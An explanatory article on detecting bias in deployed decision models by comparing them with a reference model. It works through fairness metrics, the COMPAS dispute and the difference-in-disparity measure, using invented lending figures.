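# Detecting bias in deployed models by comparing them with a reference model

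## Deployed models, groups and the metrics that compare them

Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use statistical models to make or inform decisions about people. An auditor who wants to know whether a model already in use (the deployed model) disadvantages some group can run a second model (the reference model) on the same new cases and study where the two disagree. The auditor trusts the reference model more in some stated respect, for instance because it is more accurate or because people can read its rules. If the disagreements fall more heavily on one group, that may be a sign of bias in the deployed model, but it may also have other causes. Most of the work in such an audit goes into ruling out those other causes.

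A hypothetical lender has used the same scoring model for several years. An auditor runs a newer model, fitted to more recent repayment records, on this year's 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The groups could be two ethnic groups, or women and men. The lender refused 160 people whom it would have accepted under the newer model, 100 from group A and 60 from group B. It also gave loans to 160 people whom it would have refused under the newer model, again 100 from group A and 60 from group B.

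The choice of model matters more to group A, but whether the deployed model harms group A depends on the measure of fairness. Each group has the same number of refusals under both models, so the models are equally fair by one common measure. By another, the gap between the groups is twice as large under the deployed model.

### Scores, thresholds and the four possible outcomes

A scoring model outputs a score, which here is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that an applicant will default on the loan. The lender sets a threshold and refuses every applicant whose score is above it. Statisticians call the predicted event "positive" even when it is bad news, so a positive here is a default, and a positive prediction leads to a refusal. Work on hiring often uses the opposite convention. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, uses 1 for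 the favourable decision. Anyone who applies a result from one field to the other has to check the convention first, because switching it turns false positives into false negatives.

A confusion matrix is a table with four cells, one for each combination of a positive or negative prediction and a positive or negative outcome. The counts below, for the deployed model, are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and include far more defaults than a real lender could sustain. Real counts would require the auditor to know which refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody knows in practice.

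| Deployed model | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true positive) | 300 | 180 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false positive) | 200 | 120 |
| Accepted, repaid (true negative) | 300 | 580 |
| Accepted, defaulted (false negative) | 200 | 120 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate, written p, is the share of a group for whom the predicted event in fact occurs. In group A it is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, and in group B it is 30%. The other quantities are all shares of some row or pair of rows:

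- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses. It is 300/500 in group A and 180/300 in group B, so 60% in both. The false negative rate (FNR) is the remainder, 40%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would have repaid whom the lender refuses anyway. It is 200/500, or 40%, in group A and 120/700, or about 17%, in group B.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused people who would have defaulted. It is 300/500 in group A and 180/300 in group B, so again 60% in both.

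The FPR and the PPV both depend on the 200 members of group A whom the lender wrongly refused. The FPR is their share of all the members who would have repaid, and the PPV is one minus their share of all the members the lender refused. Most of the controversy over fairness metrics is about which of these denominators to use.

### The metrics, and the wrong behind each

Demographic parity requires the same rate of decisions in both groups:

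P(refused | A) = P(refused | B)

Here the lender refuses 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a disparity of 20 percentage points. Demographic parity has many other names, including statistical parity, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026). Under this criterion, it is wrong for one group to get fewer loans, whatever the reason. The formula doesn't use outcomes, so an auditor can compute the disparity on the day of the decisions, without waiting years to see who repays. Ignoring outcomes is also a weakness, because the lender could reach demographic parity by refusing another 200 members of group B at random, which would help nobody. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) thought the criterion well suited to jobs and university places but hard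 to justify for predictions of crime, and left it out of the analysis.

The disparate impact ratio uses the same information but divides where demographic parity subtracts, and it works with the favourable decision:

P(accepted | A) / P(accepted | B) = 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71

Under the 80% rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this lender fails. The ratio can stay the same while the difference changes. If the lender accepted only 5% of group A and 7% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.71, but the gap would be two percentage points instead of twenty. A lender that accepted 90% of one group and 98% of the other would pass easily, although it refused the first group five times as often.

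The figure of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the rule has since become a general convention in fairness research. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the source of the rule, the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopts an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. The EEOC then put a proposal to rescind the guidelines on its agenda, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins described as a statement of intent, not yet a change in law.

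The change went further in lending. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule removed the "effects test" from the equal credit regulation as of July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The test had covered lending policies with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations challenged the rule in court in October. These changes affect what a court or regulator may do with the ratio, but not the ratio as a measurement.

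Equalized odds, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance, brings in the outcomes. It requires both error rates to be equal:

P(refused | would have repaid, A) = P(refused | would have repaid, B)

P(refused | would have defaulted, A) = P(refused | would have defaulted, B)

The deployed model meets the second condition, at 60% for each group, but fails the first: it turns away 40% of the people in group A who would have repaid, against 17% in group B. This is unfair to the repayers in group A, who did nothing to earn the higher rejection rate. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) states the complaint in terms of average scores: the repayers in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores."

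Predictive parity asks whether a refusal is equally well founded in both groups:

P(would have defaulted | refused, A) = P(would have defaulted | refused, B)

The deployed model passes because the figure is 60% in both groups. If it had been 40% in group A and 60% in group B, the lender would have been refusing members of group A on weaker evidence, which is close to what people usually mean by holding a group to a stricter standard.

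Calibration within groups extends the same idea from one threshold to every score. Among people with a score of 0.3, 30% should default, and this should hold in group A and in group B separately:

P(default | score = s, A) = P(default | score = s, B) = s

Chouldechova's definition requires only the first equality, while Kleinberg and colleagues require both. If calibration fails, the same score stands for different risks in different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this gives whoever uses the score a reason to treat people with equal scores differently according to their group.

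Calibration and predictive parity sound similar, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose the auditor sees only two scores, "refuse" and "accept". In both groups, 60% of refused applicants would have defaulted, so predictive parity holds. Among accepted applicants, 40% of group A and 17% of group B default, so calibration fails. A perfectly calibrated score can also violate predictive parity if most refused applicants in group A score near 0.9 and most in group B score just above the threshold.

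Calibration is also a weaker test of fairness than it looks. Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B would default on a loan. A model that gave every member of group A a score of 0.5 and every member of group B a score of 0.3 would be calibrated within both groups, but a lender that refused anyone scoring above 0.4 would refuse all of group A and nobody in group B.

### Why the metrics conflict

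It would be convenient if a good enough model could satisfy all of these at once. When base rates differ, it generally can't, and the reason is elementary. In a group of N people, the number of true positives is p × N × TPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × N people who would have repaid gives a formula that Chouldechova published with 1 − FNR in place of TPR:

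FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate for group A is 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 40%. For group B it is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or about 17%. The formula doesn't include how the model works or what data it uses, so any model with a PPV and TPR of 0.6 in both groups will have this 23-point gap when the base rates are 50% and 30%.

The lender can replace this gap with a different one. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, it would have to let the group's TPR fall from 60% to about 26%, and so lend to nearly three quarters of the group's defaulters. Or it can keep the error rates equal and give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. Chouldechova thought this was better in at least some cases, since even a small departure from equal PPVs allows a wide range of error rates. But many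 people regard a threshold that depends on group membership as discrimination in itself.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's refusal rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their refusal rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The refusal rates are therefore equal only if the base rates are equal or if the lender refuses defaulters and repayers at the same rate, which would make the model useless.

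Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result, about scores instead of decisions at one threshold. A score can be calibrated within groups and also meet two balance conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The balance conditions require the average score to be the same in both groups for people who default, and likewise for people who repay.

The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Call the average score of defaulters x and the average score of repayers y, the same in both groups by the balance conditions. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. But the average score is also p × x + (1 − p) × y. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

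y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which requires equal base rates. The only exception is when x = 1 and y = 0, where the fraction is undefined and every prediction is correct.

How much these metrics conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are, so these results don't make fairness hopeless, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. With base rates of 32% and 30%, and PPV and TPR still at 0.6, the false positive rates would differ by less than two percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The results apply to human decisions too, such as those of a loan officer working from intuition.

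### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to a dispute that began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS. This commercial tool, then sold by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges and probation officers in several parts of the United States were using such scores.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to county court records up to April 1, 2016. They checked 400 cases at random and found an error rate of 3.75%. They used the sheriff's office's classification of race. For most of the analysis, they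 defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The file for the two-year analysis holds 7,214 people. The reporters grouped scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

| Broward County, two-year file | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
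| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |

ProPublica compared error rates for Black and white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

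Northpointe analyzed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company based its case on predictive parity. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis found that COMPAS satisfied calibration.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they used different denominators. ProPublica divided the 805 Black defendants in the second row by all Black defendants who were not rearrested, while Northpointe's metric divides them by all Black defendants with a higher-risk score. Because the base rates in the file differ, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, Chouldechova's formula implies that no score with equal predictive values can have equal error rates. To match the white false positive rate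 while keeping predictive parity, COMPAS would have had to give lower-risk scores to around 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

ProPublica disputed that base rates accounted for the gap. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites a regression in which Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for criminal history, age, gender and later recidivism. In response to Northpointe's complaint about the cut-off, it also reports that counting only "high" scores increased the disparity, with a false positive rate three times as large for Black defendants.

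Another of its arguments, based on the likelihood ratio (TPR divided by FPR), is weaker. The ratio is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, which ProPublica took to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A higher score raises the odds of reoffending by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds are lower to begin with.

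The file has a flaw that went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years, but only if they had not been rearrested. This left 998 too many recidivists in the file and inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36% to 45%. With those people removed, the base rates fall to 43% for Black and 30% for white defendants, and the PPVs fall to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and the difference in base rates behind the conflict remains. Northpointe's numbers do change, and the small gap in PPV grows from about four points to about six.

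The file also records arrests, which are not the same as crimes. Researchers have used it to test fairness methods ever since, but the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports advice against doing so without considering the criminal justice context.

The arithmetic does not determine which metric should count. Chouldechova used a deliberately simple model of sentencing to show the consequences of one of them, the false positive rate. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to the penalty, then among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a twelve-month addition and the Broward gap of 21 points, Black defendants who never reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. Equal predictive values do not reduce this difference. A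 high false positive rate is much less objectionable where a high score brings extra help instead of extra punishment.

### What one model's gap leaves open

Suppose everyone agrees that the false positive rate is the right metric for the lender, and the deployed model's gap is 23 points. Some of that gap might be unavoidable with the information that applicants supply, and some might come from a model that is needlessly bad at telling which members of group A will repay. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual practice as choosing a metric, computing it and comparing it with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. This comparison cannot separate the two possibilities, because the threshold is the same however predictable the outcome is.

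If the newer model's PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each group, the formula gives false positive rates of 20% for group A and about 9% for group B. The base rates are still 50% and 30%, since these are the same 2,000 people. The gap is 11 points, half of what it was, because the newer model makes fewer mistakes, although nobody has adjusted it for fairness. The lender refused 160 people whom it would have accepted under the newer model. All of them would have repaid, and 100 of them are in group A. Subtracting one gap from the other gives the difference in disparity, here about 11 points. The refusal rates are 50% and 30% under both models, so an auditor who had looked only at demographic parity would have found no difference between them.

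American discrimination law has required a comparison of this kind. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes the three-step test for disparate impact. The plaintiff first shows a disparate effect, the employer then shows that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff finally has to identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A reference model could be that alternative if it is at least as accurate as the deployed model and has a smaller gap on the same people, provided there is good reason to trust it.

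## What makes a model fit to serve as a reference

The 11-point difference in the lender's case is evidence against the deployed model only if the auditor has good reason to trust the newer model on the question being audited. A reference model can be unfair or wrong about some people, but being more accurate than the deployed model is not enough to qualify it.

The newer model still refuses 100 members of group A who would have repaid, so it is not "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the correct answers. American bank regulators warned against this confusion in their 2011 guidance on model risk (FDIC, 2024). They wrote that a benchmark "itself is an alternative prediction" and may differ from a bank's model because of its data or methods. Medical imaging researchers have begun to drop the term "ground truth". *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*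 (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reports that a 2024 reporting checklist replaced it with "reference standard" because the label may itself be uncertain.

The newer model also has an 11-point gap, so the comparison is relative. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit for language models in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. Their measure gives how far one model has moved from another, but it does not establish that either is unbiased.

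Accuracy is an average over everyone, so it can hide a concentration of errors in one group. Suppose the auditor had picked a third model, which decides 80% of the applicants correctly, against 68% for the deployed model. It wrongly refuses 250 members of group A and 70 of group B, giving false positive rates of 50% and 10%. Its gap is 40 points and the deployed model's is 23, so the difference in disparity is minus 17 points. The deployed model then appears to favor group A, but only because the reference has a larger gap.

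Auditors can draw on several kinds of reference:

- An outcome model is one that the auditor fits to what actually happened to the people in the audit data, as Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, did for loans and for predictions of crime.
- A simple rule or the predecessor system can also serve, and the audit toolkit *Aequitas* (2018) allows for trials that compare a revised algorithm with the biases of its earlier version in production.
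- A panel of peer models consists of other developers' models doing the same task, with their average or majority answer as the standard.
- The base model is a language model as it was before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a particular use. Jeliński and colleagues used it as their main reference, though another fine-tuned version of the same base also worked.
- An auditor's labelled dataset defines a range of acceptable models, namely those whose error on the auditor's own cases stays below a threshold. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call such a range the "auditor prior".

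The reason to trust a reference model depends on its type. An outcome model is based on recent repayments, and a simple rule is one that people can read. A base model is useful because it has not undergone the change the auditor wants to investigate, though it may be less accurate than its successor and full of prejudice from its training text.

### The inference from disagreement to bias

To get from more frequent disagreement about group A to bias against it, the auditor needs five premises:

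1. The reference predicts what the decision should depend on.
2. The reference's own errors do not fall on the same group.
3. The auditor judges both models on the same cases, with comparable information.
4. The difference is larger than chance or a change in the population would produce.
5. The auditor sees the answers that users see.

Doctors make a similar inference when they evaluate a new test against an established one. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, they usually assume that the established test is always right, so they count every disagreement as an error by the new test. An auditor who skips the premises makes the same assumption about the reference model.

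A reference model can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion about bias if it predicts the wrong thing. The Broward County file, for example, records arrests, not crimes. If police patrol one district more heavily, a reference that predicted arrests perfectly would give its residents higher scores than their conduct justified. A deployed model that predicted crimes would give those residents lower scores, and would wrongly appear biased in their favour.

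Errors in the reference can create a disparity or conceal one. If the newer model accepted many members of group A who went on to default, the lender's correct refusals would look like bias. If it wrongly refused the same applicants as the deployed model, the two models would agree and the comparison would miss those errors. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured a similar distortion, which they call the "Biased Ruler" effect. They trained a model to outline breast tumours on MRI scans and scored its outlines against two standards, one drawn by expert radiologists and one by an existing automatic system that did worse on younger patients. The gap in overlap scores between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 0.040 against the experts' outlines and 0.056, or 40% larger,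 against the automatic ones, although the model's own outlines were the same in both comparisons.

Errors shared with the reference distort a comparison most when only one side of the comparison shares them. A simulation in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* compared two medical tests against an imperfect standard. The estimated difference in their sensitivity and specificity was far from the true value only when one test made the same errors as the standard and the other did not. Something similar could happen with two groups of applicants. If the reference repeats the deployed model's mistakes about group B but not those about group A, the disagreements will be concentrated in group A even if the deployed model is equally inaccurate for both groups.

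A very accurate reference can still share the deployed model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. A panel of peer models therefore provides fewer independent checks than the number of models in it.

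The reference must have information comparable to the deployed model's, so that the audit tests the model and not the data available to it. If the reference uses applicants' bank statements and the deployed model uses only a form, the two will disagree for reasons that better modelling could not have fixed. Those disagreements may still be a good reason to collect bank statements. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by training both models on the same people and the same features.

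If the model and the reference disagree on 100 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 60 of 1,000 in the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 applicants per group, the same rates would give 10 and 6 disagreements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger sample does not correct the error if the cases come from the wrong population. In an example from *P2NIA* (2025), auditing an income-prediction model trained on Californians with data from any other state distorted the measured disparity between women and men.

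Finally, a company that recognises the auditor's queries can answer them with a less biased model than the one its customers use. Even if every other premise holds, the comparison then involves a model that nobody uses.

If all five premises hold, the auditor can say that the deployed model treats group A worse than another way of deciding the same cases would.

### Four imaginary references

An exact copy of the deployed model cannot reveal bias, because its outputs are always the same as the deployed model's. The difference in disparity is zero whether the deployed model is fair or refuses every member of group A. If the outputs of a supposed copy differ, the company must be running a different version from the one it handed over, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the deployed model is fair.

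Near copies occur in practice. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, audited a model that outlines bones and discs in MRI scans of the neck. They compared its outlines of 76 scans with those of experts, and then with those of a second model whose training data overlapped with the first's. The average overlap score was 0.897 against the experts' outlines and 0.973 against the second model's. None of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference by sex, race or age when the experts' outlines were the reference, but 11 did when the second model's were, all of them for age.

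Yet the gap between the best and worst age groups had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6. The near copy agreed so closely with the model that scores within each group varied only about a quarter as much, and the tests detected a gap too small to matter to patients. Juni and colleagues suggest treating a reference as too close to the model if the model scores much higher against it than against experts, and with much less variation.

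A perfect predictor of repayment would refuse exactly the 500 members of group A and 300 of group B who would default, so every disagreement with it would be a mistake by the deployed model. But because this reference has no false positives, the difference in disparity is the deployed model's whole gap of 23 points. The auditor could get the same figure from an ordinary audit with known outcomes, and still couldn't tell how much of the gap a better model would have removed. A fallible model that the lender could actually run is a more useful reference for estimating that.

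Perfect prediction doesn't settle what is fair either. This reference has the same refusal rates as the deployed model, so it is no fairer by demographic parity. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley et al., 2017) points out that unequal rates may come from a biased assessment or from a real difference in the qualities the decision-maker is looking for, and that it can be very hard to tell which. A deployed model that agreed with the perfect predictor about every applicant would make no mistakes about repayment, but someone who thinks that past discrimination explains the higher default rate in group A could still object to it.

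The auditor might answer that objection by forcing the reference to accept 60% of each group. The lender accepts 50% of group A and 70% of group B, so at least 100 people in each group must get a different decision, however good the deployed model is. An auditor who treats those differences as evidence of bias has assumed what the audit was supposed to find out. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Barocas and colleagues describe the view that training and test data may both be so biased that it would be better to assume abilities are spread far more equally than they appear in the data. But the auditor has to justify the assumption independently of the comparison. And if the two models agreed, the auditor would know only that the lender accepts equal shares of both groups. The lender could still be refusing the wrong people in each.

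Suppose the lender's staff recorded late payments as defaults for group A but overlooked them for group B. A deployed model and a reference both fitted to those records learn the same double standard, so their decisions agree and the difference in disparity is close to zero. If the deployed model had learned less of the bias, its decisions would be more favourable to group A than the reference's, and the auditor would count those better decisions as errors.

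Two experiments support this. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the labels of a set of face photographs. When they raised the corruption level from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean labels. Parikh and colleagues also trained a model on the automatic tumour outlines and scored it against the expert outlines. Its gap between age groups was 66% wider than that of their model trained on expert outlines.

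Agreement with a reference is evidence of fairness only to the extent that the reference would have disagreed with a biased model. An exact copy of the deployed model would never disagree with it, and a model trained on the same biased labels would be unlikely to. Any reference may share some blind spot with the deployed model, so disagreement is never certain. Kim and colleagues found that one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection between the models. The 2011 bank guidance treats a close match as evidence in a model's favour but warns of a "false degree of comfort".

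### Trust for a purpose, and who decides

A reference that suits one audit may not suit another. A dentist's reading of an X-ray is a good standard for software meant to mark what dentists see, but a poor one for software meant to find disease. In one study of cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the inflamed tooth roots that tissue samples confirmed. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that one company's software detected 92.3% of lesions in a study that judged it against readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% in a study that judged it against three-dimensional scans that two specialists read blind. These two studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the standard may not explain the whole drop.

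Alkhattab and Bokhary separate three easily confused properties: whether the reference was obtained without using the data under test, how accurate it is, and whether it measures what the developer claims to detect. For example, the three-dimensional scans are independent of the X-ray but miss about a tenth of confirmed disease.

Whoever chooses the reference can strongly influence the result. The lender could truthfully present the third model, with its 40-point gap, as more accurate than its own and report that group A does well by comparison. Less deliberate versions are probably more common. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the company Anterior audits its own software, which helps to decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment in advance. The standard is the judgement of Anterior's own trained reviewers, and the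 software passes if it disagrees with them about equally often in each group. This is a sensible check on consistency, but it would miss any bias the reviewers and the software share.

The 2011 bank guidance said that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still says that people who challenge a model should be independent enough to be objective, and that checks should suit the model's purpose. But it mentions comparison with other models only briefly and omits the earlier advice on how to interpret a difference or a match. It is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI.

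An outside auditor, who according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues could be a regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users, has less reason to pick a flattering reference but must decide when to disclose it. Juni and colleagues want every fairness claim to state where its reference came from, so that readers can judge it. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows the auditor's prior can always find answers that look both honest and fair. The auditor can address both concerns by publishing the reasons for choosing the reference before the audit and the reference itself only afterwards.

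## From disagreement to a difference in disparity

The lender's two models decided about the same 2,000 people, so every applicant has a pair of decisions, and sorting the applicants by pair gives a two-by-two table for each group. False positive rates concern only the applicants who would have repaid, 500 in group A and 700 in group B. With the newer model as the reference, the invented figures are:

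| Applicants who would have repaid | Reference refuses | Reference accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, deployed model refuses | 100 | 100 |
| Group A, deployed model accepts | 0 | 300 |
| Group B, deployed model refuses | 60 | 60 |
| Group B, deployed model accepts | 0 | 580 |

The method of turning such tables into a measure of relative bias comes from a 2017 workshop paper. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, wanted to help institutions decide whether to replace an existing way of assessing risk with a new model. An auditor can use the same method on a model that is already in use. The central quantity is the difference in disparity, which they write as Δ:

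Δ = (deployed model's FPR in A − its FPR in B) − (reference's FPR in A − its FPR in B)

For the lender, Δ is the 11 points already worked out.

The signs matter because the two models' gaps can run in opposite directions. Suppose the deployed model's false positive rate is 10 points higher for group A, and the reference's is 10 points higher for group B. Subtracting the sizes of the gaps would give zero, while Δ is 20 points. Chouldechova and G'Sell chose the signed version to catch such reversals. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, also keep the sign when they measure a single model's disparity, so that the audit shows which group the model favours.

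Δ depends on agreement less than its definition suggests. Within one group, let d be the share of repayers whom only the deployed model refuses, r the share whom only the reference refuses, and b the share whom both refuse. Then

FPR of the deployed model = d + b

FPR of the reference = r + b

Subtracting one from the other removes b and leaves d − r. Doing this for both groups gives

Δ = (d_A − r_A) − (d_B − r_B)

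The formula no longer includes anyone on whom the models agree. In the lender's case, d − r is 100/500 (20 points) in group A and 60/700 (8.6 points) in group B, so the difference is 11 points, as before.

The number of disagreements doesn't affect Δ either, only the balance between the two kinds. The third model, the one with the 40-point gap, wrongly refuses 250 repayers in group A, and the deployed model wrongly refuses 200. If the 250 include all of the 200, the models disagree about 10% of the group's repayers. If the two sets don't overlap, they disagree about 90%. Δ is minus 17 points in both cases.

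The same derivation works for false negative rates, with defaulters in place of repayers. It also works for refusal rates, with all applicants in place of repayers, and then requires no outcome data. It doesn't work for the positive predictive value, because its denominator is the number of people a model refuses, which can differ between the two models.

### More disagreement is not more harm

Counting disagreements is tempting because it requires no outcomes. But the count leaves out which model was right.

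When a decision has only two options and the models disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let D be the disagreement rate in a group and c the share of disagreements that the reference gets right. The reference gains D × c in accuracy from the disagreements it gets right and loses D × (1 − c) on the others. Everywhere else the two models are right or wrong together. So

reference's accuracy − deployed model's accuracy = D × c − D × (1 − c) = D × (2c − 1)

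Suppose the deployed model and the reference disagree about 20% of applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, the reference is right in 70% of the disagreements and the deployed model in the other 30%, so the deployed model is less accurate by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 8 percentage points. In the second group, each is right in half of the disagreements, so they are equally accurate. An auditor who looked only at disagreement rates would miss this difference between the groups.

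A group with a higher disagreement rate can also lose less accuracy than one with a lower rate. A group with 40% disagreement loses no accuracy if c is 0.5, while a group with 10% disagreement loses 8 percentage points if c is 0.9. D gives only an upper bound on the accuracy a group can lose.

Comparing accuracy can also miss harm. Suppose the group that lost no accuracy has 1,000 members, and that in all 200 disagreements the deployed model refuses and the reference accepts. Half of the 200 would have repaid. The models are equally accurate, but the deployed model turns away 100 more people who would have repaid. It also avoids 100 more defaults, which helps the lender but not the people it refused. The auditor therefore has to sort the disagreements both by direction and by which model was right, as Δ does.

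Chouldechova and G'Sell build this distinction into their statistical model, which has separate parameters for Δ and for the gap between the groups' disagreement rates. They treat the gap in disagreement rates as a "nuisance" parameter, meaning that it has to be estimated but is not what they are testing.

### What labels on the disagreements can settle

The only unknown in the accuracy formula is c, and to find it the auditor needs outcomes only for the cases where the two models disagree. This helps because outcomes are often expensive to collect. The lender would need outcomes for 320 applicants instead of 2,000, but it refused 160 of those 320, so nobody can observe whether they would have repaid.

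Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, reduce data collection in the same way when testing an updated model. They collect outcomes only where the updated model disagrees with its predecessor, and rely on the predecessor's known performance for the rest. This assumes that the predecessor performs as well on the new data as it did before. In a bias audit, the assumption would have to hold for each group separately, which may be what the auditor doubts.

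For metrics other than accuracy, the disagreements may not be enough. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten cases, in which two models disagree on three. One model predicts positive for all three and the other predicts negative, but only one of the three is actually positive. The model that predicts negative therefore gets one more of the ten cases right, whatever the outcomes of the other seven.

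The auditor could also rank the same models by F1, a common score that combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. The models agree on three positive predictions and four negative ones, and the auditor knows that four of the ten cases are positive. If the three remaining positives are among the cases both models predict to be negative, the first model has the higher F1, 1/5 against 0. If they are the cases both predict to be positive, the first model has the lower F1, 4/5 against 6/7.

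Fernández-Barrios and colleagues then tested 3,200 pairs of models, each on 500 cases. The models disagreed on about 55 cases on average. When only those cases were labelled and the number of positives was unknown, either model could still have been ahead by at least 0.01 in about a fifth of the comparisons on average. Also labelling some of the cases where the models agreed settled the choice to within 0.01, using about 75 labels in total on average. The guarantee covers only those 500 cases, not future ones.

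Δ has a similar weakness, because d and r are shares of all the repayers in a group, including those on whom the models agree. Suppose the auditor knows only the outcomes of the lender's 320 disagreements, which show that the deployed model wrongly refuses 100 more members of group A than the reference does, and 60 more of group B. If group A has 500 repayers and group B has 700, Δ is 20 minus 9, or plus 11 points. If they have 900 and 200, the same disagreements give 11 minus 30, or minus 19 points. The auditor therefore needs at least a rough base rate for each group, which could be estimated from a random sample of the agreements.

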